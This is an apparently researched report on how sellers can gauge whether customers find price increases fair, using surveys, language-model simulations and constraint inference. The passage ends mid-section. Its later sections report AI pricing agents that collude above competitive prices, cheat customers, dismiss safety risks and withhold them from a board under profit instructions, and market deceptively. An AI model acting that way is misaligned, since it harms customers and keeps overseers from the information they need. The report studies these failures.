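When the richer customers did not know the reason for the discount, 86% bought from the store that charged everyone the same price. When they knew the discount went to people with less money, about 70% still did. Other versions charged customers 10 coins, or three cents, to change stores. Between 30% and 40% paid to leave a store that had introduced the discount, and about a third did so even when they knew that poorer customers could not otherwise afford the good. Only about 5% paid to move to the discounting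 store.

In one experiment, 37% of participants left when the store's manager had set the prices, compared with 30% of those who learned that an algorithm had set them. Erlei and colleagues found only weak evidence that this difference was real, so a seller should not expect customers to be much more forgiving when software sets the price.

These experiments measured what people did with money, but the sums were tiny and the stores had no other qualities that might keep a customer. The results show that many people dislike paying more than someone else even when they lose nothing by it, but they can't be used to predict how many customers a real shop would lose. Familiar discounts for students or pensioners may also offend customers less than an unfamiliar discount from an anonymous store.

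### How habit changes the reference price

Customers base their expectations on the prices they have paid. In an experiment in Herz and Taubinsky's *What Makes a Price Fair?*, buyers used to high prices were more likely to consider a high price fair than buyers used to low ones.

People can learn a pattern of prices instead of a single price. Someone who flies every summer may expect to pay $400 in August and $150 in February. Her reference price for August is $400, so a $400 fare that month doesn't count as an increase. A diner who has always paid $6 for a burger has only one reference price, and a lunchtime price of $7 is above it. If every restaurant charged more at lunchtime for several years, diners might come to expect that too.

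Knowing the pattern of price changes also helps people avoid high prices. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority studied airlines, railways, hotels, ride-hailing and live events. Its *Dynamic pricing* (2025) points out that travellers who understand how fares change can choose a cheaper flight.

Some evidence suggests that familiarity makes price changes seem fairer. Dectech's *Dynamic Pricing* reports a July 2025 survey of 1,166 people about price changes in nine industries. People rated a change as fairer if they believed they had experienced a similar one before, most often in utilities, retail and travel. The experience may not have caused the tolerance, though, since people who don't mind changing prices may travel more.

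Other surveys show little sign that airlines' long history of changing fares makes people see the practice as fair. YouGov, a polling company, asked people in 17 markets about dynamic pricing, and 39% called it fair for flights, 41% for trains and 42% for hotels. In the same survey, 40% called it fair for food delivery apps, a much newer business (Simeon, 2024, *Fair or foul?*). Support was lowest for concerts, where a third called it fair and 49% unfair (YouGov, 2024).

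*Does everyone have a price?* (Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2019) reports a November 2016 survey in which a representative sample of 1,202 Dutch adults rated 15 pricing practices from 1 to 7. For eight of these practices, the table shows the share who chose 6 or 7 (acceptable) minus the share who chose 1 or 2 (unacceptable).

| Practice | Net acceptability |
|---|---|
| A supermarket gives a discount to loyalty-card holders | +32 |
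| Students get a discount | +27 |
| A DVD costs more in its first six months | −2 |
| Holiday cottages cost more in the school holidays | −25 |
| An umbrella costs more when it rains, with plenty in stock | −47 |
| A supermarket charges more in a street with very high rents | −48 |
| An airline raises its fare when a flight is nearly full | −56 |
| A hotel booking site charges Apple users more | −75 |

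Airline pricing was less popular than charging more for umbrellas in the rain, although the Dutch had lived with it for decades. Passengers therefore seem to tolerate changing fares out of habit, without approving of them. They also have little choice if every airline prices this way. Someone who dislikes a restaurant's lunchtime price can usually eat next door, so a restaurant that copies airline pricing cannot expect its customers to be as patient.

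The supermarket result conflicts with the rule that a seller may pass on its costs. People may have thought the supermarket should absorb the rent because rent is not part of the cost of any particular item. The question also mentioned lower prices in other streets, which invited people to compare what different customers pay, a comparison they dislike.

### Recent polls on surge and personalised pricing

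In most recent polls, more people dislike dynamic pricing than approve of it, but the figures vary widely. In late 2025, 52% of 2,011 American shoppers said they disliked it, according to the University at Buffalo's *Loyalty Has a Price Tag* (2025). Ipsos' *People are not fans of dynamic pricing* reports that about six in ten Americans called it "gouging" and three in ten called it fair. *Most UK shoppers oppose dynamic pricing for groceries* (Williams, 2026) reports that 65% of 2,000 British adults disliked the idea for consumer goods, and a third said they hated it.

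Opposition is stronger when the question emphasises that customers pay different prices. In the Ipsos poll, 78% thought every buyer should pay the same. Groundwork Collaborative's *Strong Majority of Americans Want Corporations to End Deceptive Surveillance Pricing Schemes* (2026) reports a similar 80%, with 76% supporting efforts to end the practice. Talker Research instead asked Americans whether personalised pricing was more or less fair than fixed pricing. Only 37% said less fair, while 30% said more fair and 33% saw no difference. Groundwork Collaborative campaigns against personalised pricing, and HyperFinity, which produced the British survey, sells software to retailers, so both had an interest in the answers.

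About seven in ten Australians thought it unfair to charge customers different prices, according to CHOICE's *How Australians feel about being charged different prices for the same goods*. One in seven thought it fair to charge people with higher incomes more, which is consistent with the experiments on discounts for poorer buyers.

Dectech recently found that people accepted price changes more readily when they were explained by demand than by supply, the reverse of what the 1986 rule predicts. The firm suggests that customers have become familiar with surge pricing and expect brands to deal with their own supply problems. The finding also conflicts with the pandemic survey, so a seller cannot be sure whether a new explanation will make a price change more or less acceptable.

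### Writing the questions

Suppose the flashlight shop from the earlier example is thinking of raising its price from $10 to $15 during a storm. It can start by talking to a few customers to learn what they would want to know about the increase and which words they use. The consumer organisation Which? held four focus groups of this kind about airlines and event tickets.

The shop then writes a vignette that describes the plan neutrally: "A hardware shop normally sells a flashlight for $10. A storm is coming, and more people want flashlights. The shop raises the price to $15." It also writes four variations, each changing one feature.

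| Feature | Original vignette | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | More people want flashlights | The wholesaler now charges $5 more |
| Size | The new price is $15 | The new price is $12 |
| Product | A flashlight | A garden lamp |
| Who is affected | Everybody | Only people who order through the shop's app |

If a variation changed both the cause and the size, the shop could not tell which one had altered the answers. A small change in wording can cause the same problem. Friedman and Toubia found that people judged a 5% cut in university tuition fairer when the university said it was passing on savings than when it said it was making up for moving classes online. But the explanation about online classes also reminded people that they were getting something worse, which could have lowered their ratings. To rule this out, the researchers ran another study with 611 people and added a version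 that gave both reasons. People rated it about as highly as the version that mentioned only savings.

The shop should also test a version that gives no reason, because most price labels don't give one. In the pandemic survey, people who got no reason objected as often as people who blamed demand.

Each respondent should see only one version of the flashlight question, to avoid the comparison effect that the 1986 researchers found, but can still answer questions about other products. Snir and colleagues got about five answers from each person this way, and mixed the explanations so that nobody saw the same one more than twice.

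### Choosing whom to ask

The best people to ask are the shop's own customers, because attitudes differ between groups. In the Dutch survey, men, younger people and those with more education or higher incomes were more tolerant of the 15 practices. The researchers added up each person's ratings to get a score between 15 and 105. With equal income and education, a woman of 60 would score about 13 points lower than a man of 30. A shop whose customers are mostly older women would therefore get misleadingly favourable answers from a panel of young men.

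A list of current customers omits people who stopped buying because of earlier price increases. The shop should include some of them if it still has their addresses. It should also check who replies. More than 80% of the Dutch panel members completed the survey, but a shop that emails its customers will probably hear from a much smaller share. Customers with strong opinions may be more likely to answer.

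Naming the shop in the vignette can make the answers more accurate, because people judge a familiar seller partly by its reputation, as the lower ratings for airlines suggest. Answers about an anonymous "hardware shop" may not apply to the real one. But customers who read that their own shop may charge more in a storm could tell others, and the survey itself could start the backlash. A shop worried about this can describe an unnamed competitor of the same size and type instead.

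### Asking what people would do

A shop cannot tell from a fairness rating alone whether people would leave. In the small survey about cash machines that Eyster and colleagues cite, only 52% of the people who found the new charge unfair said they were likely to change banks. So did 35% of the others, perhaps just because they disliked paying more.

The question about behaviour should describe a realistic choice. Customers can say yes to "Would you shop elsewhere?" without weighing the inconvenience, so a better question is whether they would buy the flashlight at $15, drive ten minutes to a shop that charges $10, or go without. A separate question can cover where they would buy batteries next month, since Okun expected some of the loss to come later.

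The order of the questions matters too, because people who have just called a price very unfair may feel they ought to say they would leave. The shop can avoid this by asking about behaviour first, or check for it by randomising the order and comparing the answers.

### How many people to ask

A survey of a sample gives only an estimate of what all customers think. The usual 95% margin of error for a percentage is

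margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the share who gave an answer and n is the number of people who responded. In the snow shovel survey, 82% of 107 people called the increase unfair. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.82 × 0.18 / 107), or about 7 percentage points, so the true figure was probably between 75% and 89%. A hundred people were enough to show that most of the public objected.

Comparing two versions of a vignette takes more people, because chance affects both results. The number depends on how small a difference the shop wants to detect:

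people in each group = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the true shares of customers who would call each version unfair. The figure 7.85 applies if the shop makes the common choices of a 5% risk of seeing a difference where there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one (80% power).

| True shares who call the two versions unfair | People needed in each group |
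|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | About 90 |
| 60% and 50% | About 385 |
| 55% and 50% | About 1,560 |

With only 107 people in each group, the shop would miss a real difference between 60% and 50% about two times in three. Managers could easily conclude that the cause of an increase doesn't matter to their customers, when they had asked too few people to tell. If the shop only wants to know whether one version is above 50%, about 195 people are enough to detect a true figure of 60%.

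Testing the original flashlight vignette and its four variations with 385 people each would take 1,925 respondents. A cheaper plan combines the four features in all 16 possible ways and divides 770 people among the combinations. The demand explanation and the cost explanation are still seen by 385 people each, and the other three features are split the same way. But only about 48 people see any one combination, too few to judge the exact plan the shop wants to carry out. Recruiting this many people is expensive, which is one reason to consider simulated respondents.

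### Setting the decision rule

The shop should write down how it will respond to each possible result before it sees any answers. Otherwise a manager who wants the extra $590 from a storm week may decide that a 52% objection rate is tolerable.

With 385 answers to a vignette, the margin of error is about 5 percentage points. The shop might decide to charge $15 if fewer than 35% call that price unfair, keep the price at $10 if more than 55% do, and revise the plan and test it again if the result falls in between. It could also reject the increase if more than 10% say they would buy their batteries elsewhere. These cut-offs are invented, and every seller has to choose its own.

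A past price change can help with that choice. Suppose the shop raised the price of paint last year and received few complaints. It can describe that increase in the same style to a separate group. If 40% call the paint increase unfair, a result of 38% for the flashlight is less alarming, because the shop has already made an increase with a similar level of disapproval and received few complaints.

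The shop should also choose its main comparison in advance. If it tests four features that make no difference, each with a 5% risk of a false result, the chance of at least one false result is nearly 19%. It should keep the four ratings separate, although the 1986 researchers merged them into two. If 45% of people oppose each of two plans, the plan that more people call "very unfair" is more likely to lead to complaints to a newspaper.

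### Stated anger and lost custom

Even a well-designed survey measures only what people say about an imaginary purchase. Friedman and Toubia warn that fairness ratings often don't match people's stated intentions, and intentions don't reliably predict behaviour. People called for a boycott of Wendy's in 2024, but the company's sales figures showed no clear sign of one.

Every survey respondent also learns about the price change, while many real customers would never notice it. In an earlier survey of 1,233 Dutch adults by Poort and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 57% said they had never experienced online prices that differed between customers. After reading a description, more than 80% called the practice unacceptable to some degree. That figure helps predict how customers would react if they learned of the price differences, but it would overstate the immediate reaction if nobody compared prices.

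Surveys can also underestimate objections to a price. Someone who says a price is acceptable may change her mind when she is standing in the rain and needs a flashlight, or when she learns that her neighbour paid less.

A seller can use its own records to estimate part of the gap between what customers say and what they do. If customers agree to let it link their survey answers to their purchases, it can see how many of those who said they would leave did so. Suppose 30% of respondents said they would leave, and a fifth of them, or 6% of all respondents, left within six months. The seller could expect about the same fraction next time, provided the product and the alternatives were similar. It would also have to check how many customers left after saying they would stay.

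Wording can change survey answers enough to reverse a pricing decision. When the Dutch researchers described personalised prices as discounts, the share of people who found them unacceptable fell from more than 80% to about 65%. Dectech found that people judged the same high fare fairer after reading that flights are cheaper outside the summer holidays than after reading that flights cost more during them. A seller that tests only its preferred wording will therefore get overly favourable answers.

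A survey can describe a price change to one group of customers as the company would and to another as a critic would. Wendy's, for example, could have asked some customers about lower prices at quiet times and others about higher prices at lunchtime, and then planned for reporters to use the lunchtime version.

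## Using language models to predict what customers will call unfair

The full flashlight survey would need 1,925 respondents. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, could answer all the survey's questions in minutes at almost no cost. Its answers may resemble customers' answers because developers train these models on enormous amounts of text, including shoppers' complaints, news reports about gouging and arguments over what shops should charge.

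Horton, Filippas and Manning (2026), in *Large Language Models as Simulated Economic Agents*, argue that language models can stand in for people early in research. A researcher could use them to try out wordings or see which details matter, then confirm the interesting results with real respondents. All three have a financial interest in Expected Parrot, whose software runs such simulations.

### GPT-4 on snow shovels

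Horton and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-4 the 1986 question about the $15 snow shovel, with the price after the storm set at $16, $20, $40 or $100. They began each prompt with one of six political personas, such as "You are a socialist" or "You are a libertarian". They collected 100 answers for each of the 24 combinations of persona and price, or 2,400 in all.

The left-leaning personas always called the increase to $20 unfair or very unfair. The conservative and libertarian personas were more accepting, and the conservative ones objected even to $100 in only a few answers. Larger increases generally got worse ratings.

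The overall share of simulated respondents who object to the $20 shovel depends on how many personas of each kind the researcher includes, so there is no single figure to compare with the 82% of Canadians who objected. A sample of only socialists would give 100%. Horton and colleagues had no record of the Canadians' politics, but they suggest that the respondents may have leaned left because they lived in two big cities.

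In about half the combinations, all 100 answers were identical, whereas real people who share a political label still disagree about snow shovel prices. The usual margin-of-error formula for surveys would give zero for 100 identical answers, however badly they matched public opinion, and collecting another thousand answers from the same persona would not help.

### Has the model memorised the answer?

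The 1986 survey is famous, so GPT-4's training text probably included its results. A model could repeat those results and still fail to predict how people would answer a new question.

Horton and colleagues ran three checks, each with another 2,400 answers. They translated the question into ten languages, including Greek, Japanese and Arabic. They had GPT-4 write ten new scenarios, such as a bakery raising the price of a loaf from $15 to $20 before a major holiday. They also asked GPT-4 for ten "adversarial" scenarios, designed to make the same personas answer differently.

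In the new and adversarial scenarios, personas further to the right still rated the increases as fairer. The pattern changed slightly in the translations, where "liberal" personas were more accepting than moderates and conservatives were about the same, perhaps because the labels mean different things in other countries. Across the original and all three checks, each extra dollar lowered the average rating by 0.004 to 0.009 points on a four-point scale. At that rate, a $100 shovel would score only 0.3 to 0.8 points below a $16 one.

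These checks show only that GPT-4 answers consistently. The researchers did not ask people about the new scenarios, so the checks can't show whether its answers are correct. A model that called every price increase during a demand shock unfair would have passed. The new scenarios the researchers quote all involve higher demand, so they also provide little evidence of whether GPT-4 judges price increases differently after a cost shock, which is the central distinction in dual entitlement.

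In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) found that language models reproduced some published results that real people did not. One experiment tested the default effect, the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Real participants showed it for a green electricity plan but not for organ donation, the textbook example. Simulated participants showed it strongly for organ donation and not at all for electricity. Sellers should therefore be most suspicious of simulated answers to questions that resemble well-known studies.

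### Digital twins and 19 everyday fees

Peng and colleagues ran 19 studies comparing digital twins with the people they were based on. A digital twin is a language model that is given one person's answers to a questionnaire, here more than 500 questions, and is then asked to answer new questions as that person would.

In one study, 400 Americans each rated six of 19 fees, such as hotel resort fees and charges for foreign credit card transactions, from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair). The overall average was nearly the same for the people (3.28) and their language-model twins (3.27). But for seven of the 19 fees, the two averages differed by more than chance would easily explain, and some of the gaps were large.

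| Fee | People's average | Twins' average |
|---|---|---|
| Hotel fee for keeping one's own food in the minibar fridge | 2.29 | 2.23 |
| Ticket delivery, including electronic tickets | 2.56 | 3.61 |
| Faster food delivery | 3.64 | 3.00 |
| Food delivery app's service fee | 3.91 | 3.86 |
| Daily charge for a toll device in a hire car | 4.15 | 3.27 |
| Foreign transaction on a credit card | 4.30 | 3.86 |

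People rated the ticket delivery fee the third least fair of the 19 fees, but the twins rated it the fifth fairest. A ticket seller that relied on the twins would have picked one of the least fair fees as one of the safest. Across all 19 fees, the correlation between the two sets of average ratings works out to about 0.64, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. The twins were therefore informative about which fees people dislike, but not reliable for any particular fee.

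The twins' ratings also varied less than people's. The standard deviation of the overall ratings, a measure of their spread around the average, was 1.24 for people and 0.62 for the twins. This matters because the angriest customers are the most likely to complain. For resort fees, the two averages were almost equal, but if ratings followed a bell curve, about 20% of people would choose the lowest rating, compared with only 4% of twins. In another study, about whether it was fair to advertise a snack only to women, 63% of twins gave a rating of 7 out of 9, compared with 20% of people.

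Conservatives supported regulating fees less than liberals did, and the twins exaggerated this gap too. The neat political pattern in GPT-4's snow shovel simulation may partly reflect the same stereotyping.

Over all 164 outcomes in the 19 studies, the twins' average differed from the human average by about a third of a standard deviation. Peng and colleagues point out that asking about ten real people would give a similarly accurate estimate. Even with the long questionnaires, the twins predicted individual answers only slightly more accurately than the same model did with no information about the person. The researchers tried newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but got their best overall results from the older GPT-4.1.

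Simulated customers can also be better informed than real ones. Before rating the fees, participants had to pick the correct definition of each one. People got 52% right and the twins almost 100%. The study then told everyone the correct answers, so this gap cannot explain the fairness ratings. But nobody explains the fees to a real customer at a checkout, so a simulation could easily miss resentment that comes from not understanding a charge.

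### How models react to slight unfairness

The twins did not overstate people's anger about fees on average, but models in another experiment were much harsher than people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a game in which one player divides 30 points with another. An observer with 10 points can give up as many as nine of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The study compared 1,017 adults with 4,068 simulated observers run on four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1.

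People punished more often as the division became more unequal, and less often as punishing became more expensive. The models' punishment rate jumped when the division moved from 15:15 to 16:14 and stayed high through 20:10. The cost of punishing also affected the models less than it affected people. Punishment increased when observers first had to report their feelings, and the increase was larger for three of the four models than for people. A seller therefore shouldn't ask a simulated customer how it feels before asking for a fairness rating.

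The game involves points rather than prices. If models respond to price increases in the same way, they could rate a 5% increase almost as harshly as a 50% one and lead a shop to abandon small increases that most customers would accept. GPT-4 did distinguish between small and large increases in the snow shovel simulation. The direction of the error seems to depend on the model and the question, so no standard correction will work for all of them. Liu and colleagues found that the two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, weighed cost more like people do. Because results vary between models, and models have changed a great deal since that study, a seller has to test the one it plans to use.

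### Simulated customers and real purchases

Customers enforce fairness norms mainly by leaving, so sellers want to predict whether customers will leave as well as how they will rate the fairness of a price increase. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) tested whether language models can imitate people who decide not to buy. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, who were parents looking for partners for their adult children. Of these customers, 793 paid.

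Chen took 374 of these conversations, stopped each at several points and had a language model write the parent's next message. A model then classified the real and simulated messages by how close the parent seemed to buying. For parents who eventually paid, the classifications were nearly the same. For parents who never paid, 25% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. The simulated parents seemed to be weighing up the purchase 40% of the time, compared with 22% for the real ones. Where one real parent wrote "Busy", the simulated parent asked how much the service cost.

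Chen tried to fix this by telling the model that it may be uninterested or impatient. The simulated parents became more resistant overall, but the extra resistance also appeared in conversations with parents who went on to pay, so the model's responses still did not distinguish the parents who were about to leave.

These conversations came from one unusual service and none was about a price increase, but they still give sellers reason to doubt a model's simulated answer to "Would you shop elsewhere?", even if the model has predicted fairness ratings well.

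Simulated customers also notice more than real ones. In *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?*, Huang and Xiao (2026) built a car rental market in which language models played the renters. The simulated renters read the small print on 82.5% of days, whereas in a study that tracked real shoppers, between 0.1% and 1% opened a licence agreement. A simulation like this would greatly overestimate how many customers discover a hidden fee. Simulated shoppers who compared every price might have objected to Instacart's tests on the first day.

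### Checking a model against real customers

A seller can find out how far to trust a model by comparing its predictions with human answers the model cannot have seen.

1. Write about 40 new vignettes about the seller's own products, and keep them unpublished. They should include cost shocks, demand shocks, small and large increases, and different prices for different customers, because a model may handle some of these better than others.
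2. Put each vignette to about 100 customers, as in an ordinary survey.
3. Set half of the vignettes aside at random. Variations on the same story should stay in the same half, or the other half will not be a test on new cases.
4. Use the first half to choose the model, the persona and the wording of the prompt, and to work out any correction. Then leave all of these unchanged.
5. Run the model on the second half and compare the share of its answers that call each price unfair with the share of customers who did.

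The seller should also check whether the model beats a simpler method, such as guessing the average human share every time or applying the five questions from the 1986 surveys. Accuracy figures can look impressive without such a comparison. On the measure that Peng and colleagues used, digital twins scored 75%, but random answers scored 63%.

Horton and colleagues used a similar split to choose personas for games about dividing money. They mixed selfish personas with others that cared about equality or the total payout, until the mixture matched people's choices in one set of games. On a second set, the mixture's average squared error was 0.094, compared with 0.182 for models without personas.

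This test requires 800 people if each answers five questions and each of the 40 vignettes gets 100 answers. A survey comparing two versions of a single vignette needs about as many. The expense makes sense for a chain that expects to screen hundreds of price changes, but a single shop planning for one storm should ask its customers directly. Even a chain may not need a language model if it keeps asking about the same few kinds of increase. Peng and colleagues found that a conventional statistical model trained on about 75 real answers to a question predicted other people's answers as accurately as the twins did.

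### When the model ranks cases correctly but overstates anger

The next table shows invented results for the flashlight shop, with only four vignettes in each half to keep the arithmetic short. Each percentage is the share of answers in which the price was called unfair.

| Vignette | Model | Customers | Corrected forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First half, used to work out the correction** | | | |
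| Wholesaler charges $2 more for a flashlight; the shop adds $2 | 30% | 15% | |
| Shop ends a $2 discount on batteries | 50% | 35% | |
| Fans go from $30 to $33 in a heatwave | 70% | 45% | |
| Flashlights go from $10 to $15 in a storm | 90% | 65% | |
| **Second half, held back for the test** | | | |
| Wholesaler charges $5 more for a heater; the shop adds $5 | 35% | 22% | 20% |
| Garden lamps go from $10 to $12 before a festival | 60% | 37% | 40% |
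| App customers pay $2 more than customers in the shop | 75% | 57% | 52% |
| Generator hire goes from $50 to $60 a day in a power cut | 85% | 62% | 60% |

In the first half, the model puts the four cases in the same order as the customers but overstates their objections by 15 to 25 points. The straight line that best fits these four pairs of figures is

customers' share = 0.8 × model's share − 8

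with both shares in percentage points. For the garden lamps, the model's 60% becomes 0.8 × 60 − 8 = 40%. In the held-back half, the correction cuts the average error from about 19 points to 3.

The correction also changes decisions. Under the earlier cut-offs (go ahead below 35%, revise between 35% and 55%, drop the plan above 55%), a shop using the model's raw figures would revise the heater price, which customers would accept, and drop the lamp price, which only needs revising. The corrected forecasts lead to the right decision on both, but they put the app surcharge at 52%, in the range for revision, when the customers' figure of 57% means the shop should drop it. When a forecast falls within a few points of a cut-off, the shop should ask real customers.

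The line applies only to the range the shop tested. If the model's share were 5%, the formula would give −4%, which is impossible.

This kind of correction also works only if the model ranks the cases well. No upward-sloping line could have fixed the twins' rating of the ticket delivery fee, because such a line doesn't change the order of the forecasts. If the held-back half contains several ranking mistakes like this, the seller should reject the model or use it only for the kinds of price change it ranks correctly. The seller should repeat the test before switching to a new version of the model.

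### Predicting the norm and obeying it

Some sellers let a language model set prices. The model could correctly predict that 65% of customers will call $15 for a flashlight unfair and still charge $15 if its instructions mention only profit.

Small changes in those instructions can greatly affect prices. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) summarises an experiment in which language models set prices for competing sellers. One prompt stressed long-run profit and another pointed out that lower prices can increase sales, but neither included an instruction to cooperate with rivals. Both led to prices above the competitive level, but prices under the first prompt were much higher, sometimes above what a monopolist would charge. The second prompt added no new information, because agents with the first prompt already understood that lower prices sell more.

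In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) varied the model's objective. They had GPT-5.1 play sellers in a market like car repair, where the seller knows what work the customer needs and the customer doesn't. The sellers set their prices, diagnosed each problem and chose what work to do. Depending on the rules, they could skip necessary work, do unnecessary work or charge for work they hadn't done.

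| Sellers' stated objective | What the sellers did |
|---|---|
| None | Tried to cheat customers where the rules allowed it |
| Their own profit | The same |
| Avoiding inequality | Almost never cheated in single encounters, but did more unnecessary work over repeated rounds |
| The greatest total benefit | Rarely cheated, but in single encounters charged ruinously low prices |

The first row matters most to a seller that gives its agent no instructions about fairness and assumes the model will behave decently. An objective that mentions other people helps, but it can create new problems, such as prices that would bankrupt the shop. GPT-5.1 also played the customers, who responded to the price level but ignored what markups implied about the sellers' incentives. Human customers care a lot about markups, which is another reason not to treat simulated buyers as a guide to real ones.

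The choice of model can matter as much as the objective. In the rental market that Huang and Xiao built, sellers could add two charges deep in the contract. After half the renters received AI assistants that could cancel one of these charges, sellers running on the original model dropped both in only about a fifth of cases. When the researchers changed only the sellers' model, the figure was 87%. In a separate test, they announced that a conventional pricing tool would set the charges, and the figure was 89%. The tool used an ordinary profit calculation and stopped recommending the charges once too many renters avoided them.

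If a seller has its pricing agent check each price for fairness, evidence from outside pricing suggests that the agent's profit objective could distort the check. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (So, 2026) tested how eight models assessed ambiguous signs of safety violations in 3,600 trials. Adding an instruction to maximise profitability made them 6.8 percentage points more likely to dismiss the risk and 13.9 points less likely to recommend telling the board. Their written reasoning mentioned the safety concern, then used profit to justify dismissing it.

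An agent could also learn to invent excuses, such as a false claim that costs have risen. An abstract quoted in Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* reports that when researchers optimised language models to win over simulated customers, sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14%.

Separating the two jobs should reduce these risks. The model that forecasts customers' reactions does not need information about how much profit is at stake, and the limit on prices can be written in ordinary code that the pricing agent cannot change. For the flashlight shop, one line of code could reject any price above $10 plus the increase in the shop's wholesale cost.

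## Inferring the norm from how people have priced before

Besides getting opinions about a price from surveys and language models, a seller can study what experienced pricers did. If they repeatedly passed up increases that would have raised profits, a fairness norm is one possible reason.

During a gasoline shortage in 1920, Standard Oil of California rationed its supply instead of raising the price. Kahneman and colleagues compare this with the eastern United States, where gasoline cost more although there was no shortage. Eastern companies had to pay higher prices for crude oil. Standard Oil of California had its own crude, so it could not attribute a price increase to the cost of crude. Prices therefore followed costs rather than scarcity, as dual entitlement predicts.

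Someone with only the prices could see that an expected increase had not happened, but not why. The historians Olmstead and Rhode could explain it because they had the company's confidential papers. Most sellers' records contain prices, costs and sales but not the reasons for pricing decisions, so an analyst has to infer them.

### Why the instructions leave the limit out

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) describes a worker whose contract pays her for each box she carries across a room. When a vase appears in her path, she walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases, because if she broke it she could lose money, her job or her reputation, or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes would knock the vase over.

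Economists call a contract incomplete when it omits situations that nobody foresaw or that would have taken too much effort to write down. People fill the gaps from law and shared norms. An instruction to maximise profit is incomplete in the same way. A store manager who receives it understands that she shouldn't triple the price of candles in a power cut, but an optimiser uses only the profit formula.

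Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that programmers can't write every norm into software, because the right action depends on the circumstances. For example, it may be acceptable for a robot carrying boxes to break a vase in its path if the boxes hold equipment that injured patients urgently need. They argue that software will have to predict what a community would condemn, which is different from learning what individuals prefer. Even if a shop owner wants to charge $15 for a flashlight and a customer is willing to pay it, their neighbours may consider it gouging.

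The past behaviour of people who knew the norm is one source of evidence about it. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues simulated a robot entering a room where a person had been moving around. An unbroken vase stood where careless walking would have smashed it, so the robot inferred that the person wanted to keep it intact. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, a spotless carpet beside a paved path.

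Kahneman and colleagues predicted that where fairness limits prices, the most wanted items will run short. Their example is ski hotels, which charge more in peak weeks but mostly still have more would-be guests than rooms. Similarly, a shop may sell out of a popular item without having raised its price.

### Constraint inference step by step

Constraint inference means working out a hidden limit from the behaviour of people who respect it. It grew out of inverse reinforcement learning, which works out someone's goal from what they do. Different combinations of goals and limits can explain the same behaviour. Researchers therefore generally assume they know the goal and look for the smallest set of limits that explains whatever behaviour the goal doesn't, according to *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022). For a shop, the assumed goal is profit.

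A widely used approach comes from Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Applied to prices, it has four steps:

1. Predict how often a pricer who cared only about profit would choose each price.
2. List some possible limits, and discard any that the real pricers broke.
3. For each remaining limit, add up the predicted chances of all the prices it forbids. Choose the limit with the highest total, because it best explains why those prices are missing.
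4. Repeat with that limit in place, and stop when another limit would barely improve the fit.

The prediction in step 1 allows for some mistakes:

chance of a price = e^(β × its profit) / (sum of e^(β × profit) over all the prices)

A higher β means the pricer follows profit more closely. With β at 0.01, an extra $100 of profit makes a price about 2.7 times as likely. The next table applies this to the flashlight shop's storm-week profits, which ranged from $410 at a price of $8 to $1,350 at $15. Suppose the shop kept its usual price of $10 in every past storm.

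| Possible limit in a storm | Predicted behaviour it forbids | Chance of a $10 price under this limit |
|---|---|---|
| No limit | None | 0.2% |
| Never charge $20 | 28% | 0.3% |
| Never charge $15 | 69% | 0.6% |
| Never charge more than the usual price | 99.8% | 97% |
| Never charge anything except $10 | 99.8% | 100% |

The last limit fits slightly better than the one above it because it also forbids the $8 price, but a rule that forbids everything missing from the records will always fit best. Scobee and Sastry avoid this problem by considering only simple limits and adding them one at a time. Once the rule against charging more than usual has been added, banning the $8 price would raise the chance of the observed price only from 97% to 100%. That gain is below the threshold they used in their tests, so the method would stop before adding the ban.

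Scobee and Sastry tested the method on the routes that 16 volunteers took around an obstacle on the floor. They estimated the walkers' goal from routes across the empty floor, then used the routes around the obstacle to infer where people were avoiding something. The method detected the obstacle but also inferred three limits that did not exist. A seller could similarly use prices from ordinary weeks to estimate how closely its pricers follow profit, then look for changes in their pricing during a storm.

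In simulations, the method found more false limits when it had few records. It also missed a real ban on a move that hardly anyone would have chosen anyway. Likewise, a shop's records cannot reveal a norm against a price increase that would have lost money.

Newer methods create examples of the missing actions. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, 2026) make small changes to an expert's actions and predict the results. If the expert did as well as the rules allowed, any change that would have done better must break a rule, so the software treats it as forbidden. In four simulated mazes, the forbidden areas it inferred overlapped with the real ones by 0.707 on average, where 1 is a perfect match. An earlier method scored 0.425, although it also had data that could include violations. A method that needs no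 violations would suit a seller, who would otherwise have to charge customers unfair prices to find the limit. However, these researchers tested their methods on robots, mazes and walking routes, not on prices.

When the records fit several possible limits, the seller can collect more evidence. *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2025) presents software that requests the demonstrations most likely to reduce its uncertainty. A retail chain could similarly ask experienced managers what they would charge for a $10 flashlight before a storm if its wholesale price had risen by $2. A manager who says $12 is passing on the cost, while one who says $10 may be following a stricter rule against any increase in a storm.

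### Telling a fairness norm from other causes of stable prices

Suppose a shop with no limit on its price increases would raise prices on half of all storm days, but a particular shop went 20 storm days without an increase. If that shop had no limit, the chance of this would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million, so something other than short-term profit must have affected its prices.

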